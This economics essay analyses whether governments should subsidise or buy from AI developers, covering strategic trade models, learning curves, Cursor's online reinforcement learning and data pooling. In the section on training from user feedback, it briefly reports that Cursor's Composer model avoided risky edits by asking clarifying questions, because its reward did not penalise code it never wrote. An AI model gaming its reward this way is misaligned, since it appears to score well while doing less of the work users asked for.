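AI developers publish their prices and can change them overnight. The price cuts that followed OpenAI's $1 offer to American agencies look like the price competition in Eaton and Grossman's model. But a developer can serve new customers only if it has enough chips, which Anthropic orders at least a year ahead. A developer with no spare capacity has little to gain from undercutting its rivals. While compute is scarce, the more important decision is how much capacity to order, which brings the market closer to Brander and Spencer's model, where firms compete on quantity.

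That favours subsidies for capacity over subsidies that only lower the price of using a model. But scarcity also limits what a capacity subsidy can do. If chip makers can't increase production, a subsidised developer can expand only by outbidding others for the same chips. This raises chip prices, and much of the public money goes to chip makers, which are often foreign.

Developers also compete on quality, which neither example includes. A rival whose model falls behind may accept a smaller market share, or it may spend more on research to catch up. The home country gets the gain that Brander and Spencer describe only if the rival accepts the smaller share.

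### How many firms, and whose profits?

The first example has one firm on each side, but the best policy depends on the number of firms. With two identical home firms and one foreign firm, the best subsidy is zero. With three home firms, the government should tax exports instead, because the home firms are already taking too much business from each other. In general, if all firms are identical, a subsidy benefits the home country only when there are at least as many foreign firms as home firms. The United States has at least four frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), so the argument for subsidising them depends on how many Chinese companies count as equal competitors.

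A country gains less from a subsidy if its only developer is weaker. If the home firm's unit cost is 60 instead of 40, the best subsidy falls from 15 to 5, and it raises the country's net gain by less than 6, compared with 50 before. The effect is the same if the firm's cost stays at 40 but buyers value its model at 20 less per unit. The theory therefore gives more support to helping a company that is already competitive than to helping one catch up. This weakens the theoretical case for South Korea's programme, whose models were still well behind the frontier in 2026.

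The theory also requires profits to last. Goldfarb and Trefler consider this its biggest logical problem, because if other firms can enter freely, they will keep entering until nobody expects to make a profit. Suppose training a model costs 200. In the original example, each of the two firms would have 200 left after training. That would attract a third firm, and each firm would then sell 15 units and earn 225, leaving only 25 after training. A subsidy in such a market may do little more than pay for extra training runs.

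Entry into frontier AI is expensive, but new companies do enter. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 it had one of the four American defence agreements. Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue far exceeds the cost of serving customers but did not cover all its costs in the first half of 2026. Brander and Spencer's model requires only that the price exceeds the cost of serving one more customer, which appears to be true for Anthropic. It is still uncertain whether developers will earn more than enough to repay their investment.

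Even if the profits last, they may not all stay in the country. In the example, the subsidy of 15 costs taxpayers 450 and gives the firm's owners an extra 500, a national gain of 50. If foreigners own a tenth of the shares, they receive 50 of the 500, which cancels that gain. Anthropic's planned share sale would make it easier for foreign investors to buy in. Raising the taxes to fund a subsidy also reduces economic activity. If that loss is more than about 11 cents for each $1 raised, the subsidy in the example leaves the country worse off even without foreign shareholders.

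The firm also has a strong reason to ask for too large a subsidy. If the government pays 30 per unit, the country nets 400, the same as with no subsidy, while the firm's profit rises from 400 to 1,600. A company can therefore profit from lobbying for a subsidy even after the public benefit has gone. Goldfarb and Trefler warn about this kind of capture and cite Airbus, which was still receiving subsidies after four decades, as a sign that temporary help can become permanent.

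### Knowledge has to stay at home

Goldfarb and Trefler still think AI could suit strategic trade policy better than most industries, because several of its features could keep competitors out and so protect profits.

One source of economies of scale in AI is data. Statistical predictions improve with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs four times as much data to halve its error, which suggests that very large firms gain little from having even more. But many search queries are so rare that Microsoft may have seen them only two or three times, while Google has seen them more often and can answer them better. Better answers attract users, who supply more data. Governments also hold useful data. Ontario's government, for instance, has health records on 14 million people, and giving local firms privileged access to them would amount to a subsidy.

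The other barriers come from the cost of an AI team. A firm has to pay expensive specialists before it can sell anything, which favours large firms and those with many uses for the same team. Google's parent company Alphabet, for example, has a search engine, YouTube and self-driving cars. Such a firm can also use data from one product to improve another.

Goldfarb and Trefler put the data effect into a model of search engines in which a firm's market share rises faster and faster with the quality of its chief scientist. This assumption, which they admit is ad hoc, leads to a market in which a few firms earn very large profits that newcomers can't easily compete away. If China then subsidises Baidu, its largest search engine, or shuts out Google, more of the profits go to China. The policy works by making large firms larger, so Goldfarb and Trefler warn that it won't produce broadly shared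 prosperity.

Their account of costs is now out of date. In 2017 they described staff as the main fixed cost, since firms could rent hardware from cloud companies. Anthropic now spends billions of dollars a year on compute that it doesn't use to serve customers, so the barrier to entry is probably higher than they thought. Their argument about data is harder to apply to language models. A search engine learns directly from which results people click on, but a language model may not learn as much from its customers.

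All of this also depends on the knowledge a subsidy produces staying in the country. Goldfarb and Trefler explain why with a model in which each firm's productivity is proportional to Q^a, where Q is the industry's total output and a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.1. If firms learn only from others in their own country, Q is national output, and a country that doubles its output becomes about 7% more productive while its rivals' productivity doesn't change. If firms learn from the whole world, Q is world output, and a country that produces a tenth of it raises productivity everywhere by about 1% when it doubles its own output. In that case, a Canadian subsidy would help the world without giving Canada any advantage.

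The evidence is mixed on whether AI knowledge stays local or spreads abroad. Researchers publish their methods and move between countries, and firms imitate each other's products. Research from the 1990s on computer memory chips found that this kind of learning between firms was entirely international. Yet AI companies cluster in a few cities and open offices where particular scientists live. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began in London and opened its first foreign office in Edmonton, Canada, because a leading researcher lived there. Goldfarb and Trefler also cite a study which found that close colleagues of a star scientist publish less after the scientist dies. They take this as a sign that knowledge spreads locally, although close colleagues can work in different countries.

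Some knowledge probably stays local for a while, such as practical experience of running a large training project, but published methods probably don't. A subsidy for knowledge that stays local is more likely to help the home country in particular. Goldfarb and Trefler prefer training for AI scientists and research support that is open to all firms and universities over subsidies for chosen companies. They also suggest copying Singapore, which has required students to repay their loans if they don't work in the country for a minimum period.

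### Other reasons to call AI strategic

The requirement that knowledge stays at home corresponds to the "nationalization" term in Ding and Dafoe's formula for strategic assets. They distinguish three ways an asset can be strategic, and winning profits is only part of their account.

"The Logic of Strategic Assets" describes three logics that can make an asset strategic. Strategic trade theory is closest to the cumulative logic, which applies to industries with high barriers to entry, where early leaders keep their advantage. The paper's example is aircraft engines, in which Chinese firms still lag behind despite state support. The infrastructure logic covers technologies with wide spillovers, such as the American railways, and the dependency logic covers vulnerable supplies, such as Germany's nitrates.

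A policy that serves one of these aims can damage another. Ding and Dafoe note that export restrictions on strategic assets often slow a country's own innovation. A ban on selling an AI model abroad might keep it from rivals, but the developer would also lose revenue that could have paid for the next model.

Governments have a poor record of choosing what to treat as strategic. From 1989 to 1992, the US Defense Department published annual plans that named 20 technologies as critical. Ding and Dafoe find that American policymakers repeatedly misidentified strategic assets during the technological rivalry with Japan in that period.

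### When both countries can gain

A subsidy contest can turn out better if each buyer makes a product more valuable to other buyers. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* models this situation with a home firm and a foreign firm that both sell to consumers in the home country. Each government subsidises its own firm's research, and the home government can also tax the foreign firm's sales.

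The outcome depends mainly on two numbers. One is b, the strength of the network effect, which runs from 0 up to (but not including) 1. The other is m, which is 1 if the products are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if each makes the other more useful. When the products are unrelated, the home government should pay this share of its firm's research costs:

1 / (3 − 2b).

That is a third with no network effect and a half when b is 0.5. A firm with market power sells less than would be best for consumers, and a network effect makes the shortfall worse because buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to other buyers.

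When the products do affect each other's sales, one government's subsidy gives the other a reason to pay more. In the first example, by contrast, a foreign subsidy of 12 lowered the best home subsidy from 15 to 12. In the paper's simulations, if the products are moderate substitutes (m = 0.25), the foreign country loses from the contest however strong the network effect is. Both countries gain if the products are almost unrelated (m = 0.01) and the network effect is strong enough, and both can gain if the products complement each other. The parameter values are illustrative, and the paper's industrial examples are chips and electric vehicles, not AI models.

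Two general-purpose models that can each write software and draft contracts are close substitutes, which is the unfavourable case for a subsidy. A frontier model and a specialised application built on it are complements. This suggests that a country without a leading developer may do better to subsidise applications than a rival model, if the network effects are strong enough. It would still depend on a foreign supplier for the model.

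### Estimates for actual subsidies

None of these examples shows how large the effects are in practice. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026) simulate how the subsidies that governments introduced between 2015 and 2023 would affect trade in the long run. Complete spending figures don't exist for those years, so the researchers estimate the amounts from the number of subsidies each country announced. In their model, an industry becomes more productive as it grows.

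If China alone had changed its subsidies, its exports in strategic sectors such as electronics and pharmaceuticals would have risen by about 12% and its imports in those sectors would have fallen by 8%. If the EU or the United States alone had done so, its exports would have risen by only about 2%. The difference is largely because China directs more of its money to industries with strong economies of scale, while the EU and the United States spend relatively more on sectors such as agriculture.

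When all countries subsidise, China's share of world electronics exports rises from 39% to 45%, and employment in electronics falls by 6% in the United States and 2% in the EU. Real wages rise in most countries, but the cost to taxpayers is greater than the gain, so world real income falls. Adding the American and Chinese tariffs in force by March 2026 brings the global loss to 0.3%.

In the Brander–Spencer example, by contrast, the world gained when both governments subsidized their firms, because the two firms had been limiting output to keep prices high. The IMF model assumes perfect competition, so subsidies can't correct this kind of underproduction or capture monopoly profits. They can still help by expanding industries with economies of scale, but the actual subsidies were so poorly targeted that these gains didn't cover their cost.

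The size of the trade effects is uncertain. When all countries subsidise, China's strategic exports would rise by only 5% if there were no economies of scale, but by more than 40% under a different set of published estimates for economies of scale. The figures also exclude tax breaks and cheap loans, which are a large part of state support.

These results apply more to chips and servers than to AI models. Rotunno and colleagues count access to a model as part of the services sector, and they assign that sector no subsidies or economies of scale. A subsidy to a model developer could have much larger effects than the simulation allows if developers become better or cheaper as they serve more customers.

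## Do AI developers learn from deployment?

A government contract gives a developer revenue, but so would a grant. Buying has an extra benefit if serving customers teaches the developer something it couldn't learn as cheaply in the laboratory. Economists call this learning by doing, and they usually measure it with the learning curve introduced earlier, which gives the cost of the nth unit:

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

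If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the tenth costs about $48, the hundredth $23 and the thousandth $11. Each tenfold increase in output roughly halves unit cost, but takes ten times as many units as the previous increase.

A purchase therefore lowers a developer's costs less if the developer has already sold a lot. An order for 100 units cuts the cost per unit by 20% if the developer has already sold 100, but by 0.3% if it has sold 10,000. At Anthropic's average costs, serving the $100 million government contract discussed earlier would cost about $15 million. That is 0.6% of what the company spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so on this curve the contract would lower its costs by at most 0.2%. A young developer with few customers could learn far more from the same contract.

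The 20% is an assumption. Measured rates differ widely between industries, and there is no settled figure for frontier AI. The formula also doesn't specify what the developer learns. Deployment could make a model cheaper to run, supply training data, show which products work, or make customers more skilled with one family of models.

### Cheaper serving

Engineers who run a busy service can see which requests are common, reuse work that many requests share, and group requests so that each chip handles several at once. In June 2025, less than two months after launching its o3 model, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%. The price of a million input tokens fell from $10 to $2, and that of a million output tokens from $40 to $8. OpenAI said that it had improved the software that serves the model and that the model itself was the same. But it did not publish its costs, so it may also have accepted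 a lower profit.

Some of the savings from heavy use come from economies of scale rather than learning. For example, processing requests in groups saves more when many arrive together, so the saving shrinks if traffic falls. If engineers learn a better way to group requests, that method remains useful at any level of traffic. A two-year government contract therefore provides scale only until it ends, but what engineers learn from it can last longer.

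Whoever runs the model gets these savings, and that may not be the company that sells the product. Cursor makes a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor that August. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* puts the price at $60 billion and says Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, noted that as people used Cursor more, the extra use went through the same expensive outside models, so the company could grow without becoming proportionally more efficient. A state would have the same problem if it subsidised a domestic company that resells foreign models.

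When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) promised customers better models at lower cost. It said access to SpaceX's huge fleet of GPUs would make this possible, and did not cite its own experience of serving customers.

### Training on what users do

Cursor's engineers have described in unusual detail how they train models on live use. One of the company's models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simple scoring rule. The model gets 0.75 points when a user accepts its suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

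0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The real rule is more complicated. Cursor releases a version, records how users react and trains the next version on the results. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes up to two hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If people used the tool as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users mainly got fewer unwanted interruptions. The model had become better at judging when to make a suggestion, but not necessarily at writing code.

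Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is easy to simulate in training, but its user is not. They report an A/B test, which compares two versions with different users over the same period. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

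This is better evidence than a trend over time, because market-wide changes such as lower chip prices affect both groups of users. The gains are small, though, and the company reported them itself, without a margin of error. Repeated cycles could add up to much larger gains, or the easy improvements could soon run out.

Training on user feedback can also produce behavior the developer doesn't want. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A developer therefore needs skilled researchers as well as users.

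SpaceX wanted Cursor partly for its data. In its share prospectus, SpaceX called the data from programmers' interactions valuable, according to International Business Times' *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup*. In July 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with Cursor, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*). Cursor's data was part of a training set of more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which also included social media posts and official documents (SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*).

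Grok 4.6 followed in August, with further training on anonymised Cursor data. It scored 65.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 54% for Grok 4.5 at the same effort setting. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also describes a longer training run, more model-generated data and a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's users. The data had not put SpaceXAI clearly ahead, either. On the day the purchase closed, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

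When people use a model through another company's product, that company may get the usage data instead of the model's developer. Cursor's customers can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Cursor sees how those customers work, and it now belongs to SpaceX, a rival of both developers. OpenAI announced in August that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, but in December it decided to keep them in the product, which is now called Grok Build (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). If a government subsidized AI use through such a product, the intermediary could learn more than the developer.

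US federal purchases provide even less training data. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to include contract terms that bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. This applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to National Law Review. The memo exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed a clause that would prohibit vendors from using government data for model training, according to PubKGroup, which covers federal contracting.

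Such rules are justified, but under them a developer that sells to a federal agency earns revenue and learns much less than it would from a customer who shares data. A government that wants its purchases to improve the model must decide which records the developer can safely use. Subsidies for private users avoid the federal restriction, though companies also have confidential data to protect. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a case where employees feared that protections had failed.

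### Knowing what to build

Developers also learn which products people want and how to fit a model into the software those people already use. Cursor began by completing a few lines of code and now sells agents that carry out whole tasks. Its Cloud Agents work on remote machines, and customers can start them from a phone or from the messaging service Slack. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for AI developers, Cursor built these agents alongside the system that trains its Composer model, so it could design the product and the training environment together.

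*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives an average cost of $0.44 per task for Composer 2.5 in Cursor, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Part of the difference may come from fitting the model to the product, but a smaller model or a lower profit margin would also reduce the price.

Cursor did not have to train a model from scratch to gain experience with a product. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* reports that an earlier in-house Cursor model was an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. A country without a frontier developer could use the same approach by supporting companies that know their customers well and build on an open model from elsewhere. But the advantage may not last. Claude Code took many of Cursor's customers despite Cursor's early lead in coding tools.

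### What customers learn

Customers gain experience too. A company's staff find out which instructions a model follows reliably, where it fails and how to test its answers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of this know-how, in which a company that adapts an AI model for its own users can later adapt models from the same family more cheaply. In this theory, the know-how gives the customer a reason to return and affects what the developer can charge, but it doesn't improve the developer's technology.

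The home developer gets less of this benefit if the know-how also works with other models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a theoretical paper on when companies should adopt AI, distinguishes skills tied to one system from skills that survive a change of model. Staff may learn a great deal from a large installation, but most of it may be useless when a new model arrives. A small trial can be more useful if it leaves the company with its own tests and a clear description of its work. A subsidy based on the number of tokens used would not account for this difference.

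Customers also throw away much of what they could learn from. When an employee corrects a model's draft, the correction shows what the model got wrong. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that companies discarded such records by default in every deployment its researchers had seen. This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience, not a survey, but it suggests that more use doesn't automatically lead to more learning. There is little direct evidence on how fast customers get better at using one family of models, or how much of that skill they keep when they switch.

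### Pooled and fragmented data

Tong and Manea's paper, cited earlier on Chinese robots, also contains a general model of what they call learning by deploying. Companies install capacity in a first period, and its use produces data that make the technology more productive in a second. Each company learns only from its own use if the data are fragmented, but from every company's use if they are pooled. A developer that trains one model on all its customers' interactions is pooling their data, while one that gives each customer a separate private copy keeps the data fragmented.

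The figures below are invented to illustrate Tong and Manea's result in a simple version where nobody adds capacity later. Two companies each install 100 units, and each unit initially produces 1. A company deciding whether to install one more considers what that unit will produce in the second period and how much the unit's data will improve the other 100.

| How learning proceeds | Return with own data only | Return with pooled data | Return with pooled data, including the other company's gain |
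|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but persistent | 1.20 + 0.19 = 1.39 | 1.38 + 0.17 = 1.55 | 1.38 + 0.34 = 1.72 |
| Steep but brief | 1.40 + 0.10 = 1.50 | 1.42 + 0.005 = 1.425 | 1.42 + 0.01 = 1.43 |

In the persistent case, data from 100 units raise productivity by 20%, and data from 200 raise it by 38%. Pooling makes the extra unit more attractive. In the steep case, the first 100 units raise productivity by 40%, but the next 100 add almost nothing. Pooling then makes the extra unit less attractive, because the system has already learned nearly everything from the other company's data.

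The last column shows when a subsidy could help. A company ignores the benefit of its data to the other company, so it installs too little. That benefit is 0.17 in the persistent case and 0.005 in the steep one. A rapid early improvement is therefore a poor reason to subsidise use. The government needs to know whether the developer still learns from additional users. It may soon stop learning from common requests, as Goldfarb and Trefler's discussion of search data suggests, but may keep learning from rare ones for much longer.

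Competition can discourage companies from pooling their data, because the extra output lowers prices. Suppose the price of what they sell is 100 minus their total output, and their capacity is fixed and costs nothing to run. If pooling raises output from 40 to 50, revenue rises from 2,400 to 2,500 and both companies gain. If it raises output from 60 to 75, revenue falls from 2,400 to 1,875, so they would rather not share, even though customers would benefit from the lower price. Tong and Manea conclude that neither a uniform subsidy for early use nor a general duty to share data suits every industry.

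Their main model leaves out how the technology's seller sets prices. They suggest that a seller who expects to learn a lot from early use might charge less at first to encourage it. OpenAI's $1 offer to American agencies could be an example, but the hope of winning long-term customers would also explain it, and federal rules limit what OpenAI can learn from the agencies' data. If a seller already discounts in order to learn, there is less need for a subsidy to encourage use.

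Pooling may also fail because customers need different things. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) examines a hiring platform that gives applicants a standard psychological test and builds a separate model for each employer. Each model predicted well which applicants would stay with its own employer, but did no better than chance for other employers. Programming needs probably vary less between companies, since they all want code that doesn't crash. Deciding which benefit claims need a second check may be more like hiring.

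### Why falling prices don't prove learning

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

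Learning by doing at the assumed rate could hardly explain the fall in prices on its own. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, that output would have to grow about 150-fold for costs to fall to a fifth, and nearly 1,300-fold for them to fall to a tenth. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues mention 10- to 100-fold increases in the volume of requests. Even a hundredfold increase in cumulative output would cut costs by a factor of only 4.4. A steeper learning curve would fit the prices better, but choosing it for that reason assumes that learning caused the fall.

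Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They looked only at open models, which many companies can host, so that changes in one developer's profit margin would matter less. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Some of these algorithms may have come from watching how people use models, but laboratory research could also have produced them.

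A company may charge less to win customers from a rival, whether or not it has learned to run its models more cheaply. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Anthropic was charging $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

### Catching up with less use

If deployment experience were decisive, the developers with the most customers should pull steadily ahead. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Test results in SpaceXAI's August 2026 model card are more mixed. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 69% on DeepSWE, close to the 74% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5. On a test of circuit and chip design, Kimi K3 scored 38.3%, far behind Opus 5's 61.6%.

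A newcomer can also come close to the leading developers. In SpaceXAI's own comparison on a broad index of AI ability, Grok 4.6 scores 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Earlier heavy use had not guaranteed xAI a lasting position. The investor Tunguz notes that its models were processing nearly 6 trillion tokens a week on the marketplace OpenRouter by November 2025, rivalling Anthropic and OpenAI there, but their popularity collapsed in early 2026. OpenRouter is only one of several ways to reach a model, so this is weak evidence of xAI's total use.

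These cases weaken the claim that a developer needs a huge customer base to reach the frontier, but they don't show that having users is worthless. Followers can benefit indirectly from the leaders' customers by studying the leaders' published methods, hiring their staff or training on their models' answers. Open-weight models also have many users. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba can study these adaptations, though it doesn't see what people ask models running on their own machines.

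### Separating the causes

Better records of serving costs would help most with the first question, whether developers learn to run models more cheaply. A developer could record the chip time needed to generate a million tokens, keeping the model, chip type and response speed fixed. If chip time fell as cumulative use grew, even between weeks with similar traffic, cheaper chips and economies of scale could not explain the drop. The developer would also need to record when its research teams introduced improvements that did not depend on customer use.

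To test whether user interactions are useful training data, a developer could train otherwise identical versions of a model on none of them, a tenth of them and all of them, using the same amount of compute for each. Comparing the versions on new tasks would show whether the data help and whether the benefit persists as they accumulate. Federal rules make a rougher comparison possible. If a model improves more on work for private customers who share their data than on similar work for agencies that don't, the data may be the reason.

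A ministry could measure what users learn by giving half its offices access to a model six months before the rest. It would then compare the two groups on the same tasks, first with that model and later with one from another developer. If the experienced group did better with both models, its skills would be transferable. If it did better only with the first, the subsidy would have trained customers for one company. Product knowledge is harder to test, but records of which customer requests led to new features, and how quickly rivals copied those features, would give some idea of its value.

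Without such data, researchers could compare total use with model quality over time, but a correlation between them wouldn't show which caused the other. More people use a model when it gets better, and developers buy more chips and do more research when they have more customers.

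## When is buying better than subsidising?

If a developer learns from serving customers, as a young company with few customers may, the state can help it cut its costs by buying its service or by paying for research that has the same effect. The choice depends largely on what the service is worth to the state and how much of the new knowledge reaches foreign rivals.

### A purchase and a grant that cost the same

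We can extend the earlier two-firm example of export subsidies to compare buying with subsidising. As before, both firms sell in a third country, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. We add an earlier period in which the state can help the home firm lower its later unit cost by 6, to 34. If the foreign firm's unit cost also falls by a share f of this saving, the home firm sells 24 − 2f units and earns a profit of (24 − 2f)².

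| Share of the saving that leaks | Home firm sells | Foreign firm sells | Price | Home profit | Foreign profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving at all | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| None | 24 | 18 | 58 | 576 | 324 | 882 |
| Half | 23 | 20 | 57 | 529 | 400 | 924.5 |
| All | 22 | 22 | 56 | 484 | 484 | 968 |

Suppose the home firm learns how to make this saving if the state buys 20 extra units in the early period. Supplying them costs 800, and the state values each at 35, or 700 in total, so the net cost to the country is 100. The price the state pays doesn't affect this figure, because anything above cost goes to the home firm's owners. If none of this knowledge leaks, the firm's later profit rises by 176 and the country is 76 better off.

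A research grant might also cost 100 and lower the home firm's unit cost by 6. But researchers publish papers and change jobs, so suppose the foreign firm's unit cost falls by half as much. The home firm's profit then rises by 129 and the country gains 29 after paying for the grant, which is 47 less than it gains from buying.

This result depends on the state getting good use out of the service. If the state values each unit at v, buying brings a net gain of 176 − 20 × (40 − v). The grant is better than buying if v is below 32.65, and the net gain from buying falls to zero when v is 31.2.

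The ranking also reverses if knowledge from deployment leaks more than knowledge from research. If the rival picks up everything the home firm learns from its customers, buying leaves the country 16 worse off, while the grant still leaves it 29 better off. Deployment could well leak more than research in AI, because anyone who can query a model can try to train another one on its answers, whereas a developer can keep an unpublished training method secret, at least until somebody who knows it leaves.

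Leaks matter much less if the customers live in the home country, because they benefit from the further drop in price when the foreign firm's costs fall too. The saving's total value to the country, counting the buyers' gain and the home firm's profit, is 258 if nothing leaks, 253.5 if half leaks and 252 if everything does. A government that mainly wants cheap AI for its own businesses therefore has little reason to choose between buying and research on the basis of leaks, though a government that wants export profits does have reason to consider them.

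### What could change the answer

The example assumes that both routes are certain to work, that the foreign firm does no research in response, that a later profit counts as much as an earlier cost, and that the state's order doesn't displace private customers. It also leaves out factors that could reverse the result.

Most importantly, the home firm might have acted without help. It gains 176 from the experience, so it could afford to lose up to 8.8 on each of the 20 early units. If private customers valued the units at 35, the firm could charge that price, lose 100 on them and still gain overall. It would also pay for the research without support, since the research costs 100 and earns it 129. Public money adds something only if the firm can't borrow, can't find early customers, or ignores benefits that go to other people.

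Benefits that a firm ignores can justify a grant. Suppose a more expensive research project costs 150 and half of its results leak. The firm would earn only 129 from the project and turn it down, even though it is worth 253.5 to a country where all the customers live. A grant of slightly more than 21 would get the firm to go ahead.

Buying also takes more tax money. Even at cost price, the 20 units cost 800, while the grant costs 100. If every dollar raised costs the economy an extra 10 cents, the gain of 76 from buying becomes a loss of 4, while the gain from the grant falls only from 29 to 19. The two routes are equally good when the extra cost is about 6.7 cents per dollar. A ministry can avoid much of this extra cost if the AI service replaces something it already pays for, because it then doesn't have to raise the full 800.

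The example also works only if the firm has little experience. A saving of 6 on a cost of 40 is 15%, which a firm would achieve by doubling its cumulative sales from 20 to 40 if each doubling cut costs by 15%. On the same learning curve, a firm that had already sold 200 units would save only about 0.9 per unit, and its profit would rise by 24. The state would then have to value each unit at at least 38.8 to break even. A purchase from an established developer therefore has to be nearly worth making for the service alone.

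### If the government cannot commit itself

Learning by doing is a traditional argument for supporting young industries. Leahy and Neary (1999), in *Learning by Doing, Precommitment and Infant-Industry Promotion*, examined whether it strengthens the case for a subsidy when the young firm has a foreign rival. They extended Brander and Spencer's model to two periods. The more a firm produces in the first period, the lower its costs are in the second, and the government pays a subsidy per unit in each.

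The best early subsidy depends on whether the government can commit itself in advance to the later one. Let r be the amount by which each early unit lowers the home firm's later unit cost, and suppose the foreign firm has nothing left to learn. With the prices and costs of the example above, and firms that can't commit to their own future output, Leahy and Neary's formulas for the early subsidy become

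15 × (1 − 2r/3) / (1 − r) with government commitment, and

15 × (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) without it.

| Later saving from each early unit (r) | Best early subsidy with commitment | Best early subsidy without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.3 | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.4 | 18.3 | 5 |

The row for 0.3 matches the purchase described earlier, where 20 units saved 6. With commitment, the best early subsidy rises as learning gets faster, as supporters of young industries would expect, but without commitment it falls.

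A government that sets its subsidy afresh in the second period will pay more to a firm with lower costs, because that firm can win more business from its rival. The firm anticipates this and overproduces early to lower its costs and earn a larger subsidy later. At r = 0.3, each extra early unit raises the later subsidy by 0.15 per unit, which is worth about 6.4 to a firm that expects to sell about 43 units later. The government therefore has to offer a smaller subsidy at the start to discourage this wasteful production.

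If the foreign firm has stopped learning, the country ends up equally well off with or without commitment, because the subsidised firm's incentive to produce makes up for the smaller subsidy. But the cost of raising taxes also matters. If each dollar of subsidy costs the economy $1.10, the best subsidy without any learning falls from 15 to about 8, and above $1.33 the government should tax the firm instead. When raising taxes is only mildly costly, a country may do better without commitment, because it pays out less in the early period.

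Leahy and Neary consider the scenario without commitment more realistic. In their view, governments can fix a subsidy for weeks or months, but not for the years a firm needs to mature. They conclude that the case for subsidising high-technology exporters may be weaker than many people think.

Their result reverses if firms compete on price. Without commitment, fast learning can then turn the best early policy from a tax into a subsidy. The model leaves out leaks to rivals and the entry of new firms. When both governments pay subsidies, the home country usually does worse than under free trade, unless its firm has a large cost advantage.

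Unlike these subsidies, a purchase gives the state a service, but it can create a similar incentive. A developer has a reason to serve agencies at a loss now if it expects them to renew on terms that favour it once their staff depend on its model. A government could reduce this incentive by agreeing the renewal price at the start.

Neary and Leahy (2000), in *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic Oligopolies*, extend the analysis to research, capacity and other long-term decisions. They find that the best subsidy is zero if the home firm can commit itself as well as the government can. AI developers may be able to do this. Anthropic, for example, orders computing capacity further ahead than many governments set their budgets. If rivals know about such orders, a developer may not need a subsidy to convince them that it will expand.

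### Subsidising research

Economists usually recommend subsidising research whose results spread to other domestic firms. Leahy and Neary (1999), in *R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy*, show that this advice can fail when firms also use research to gain an advantage over foreign rivals. In their model, two home firms in different industries learn from each other's research, and each has a foreign competitor.

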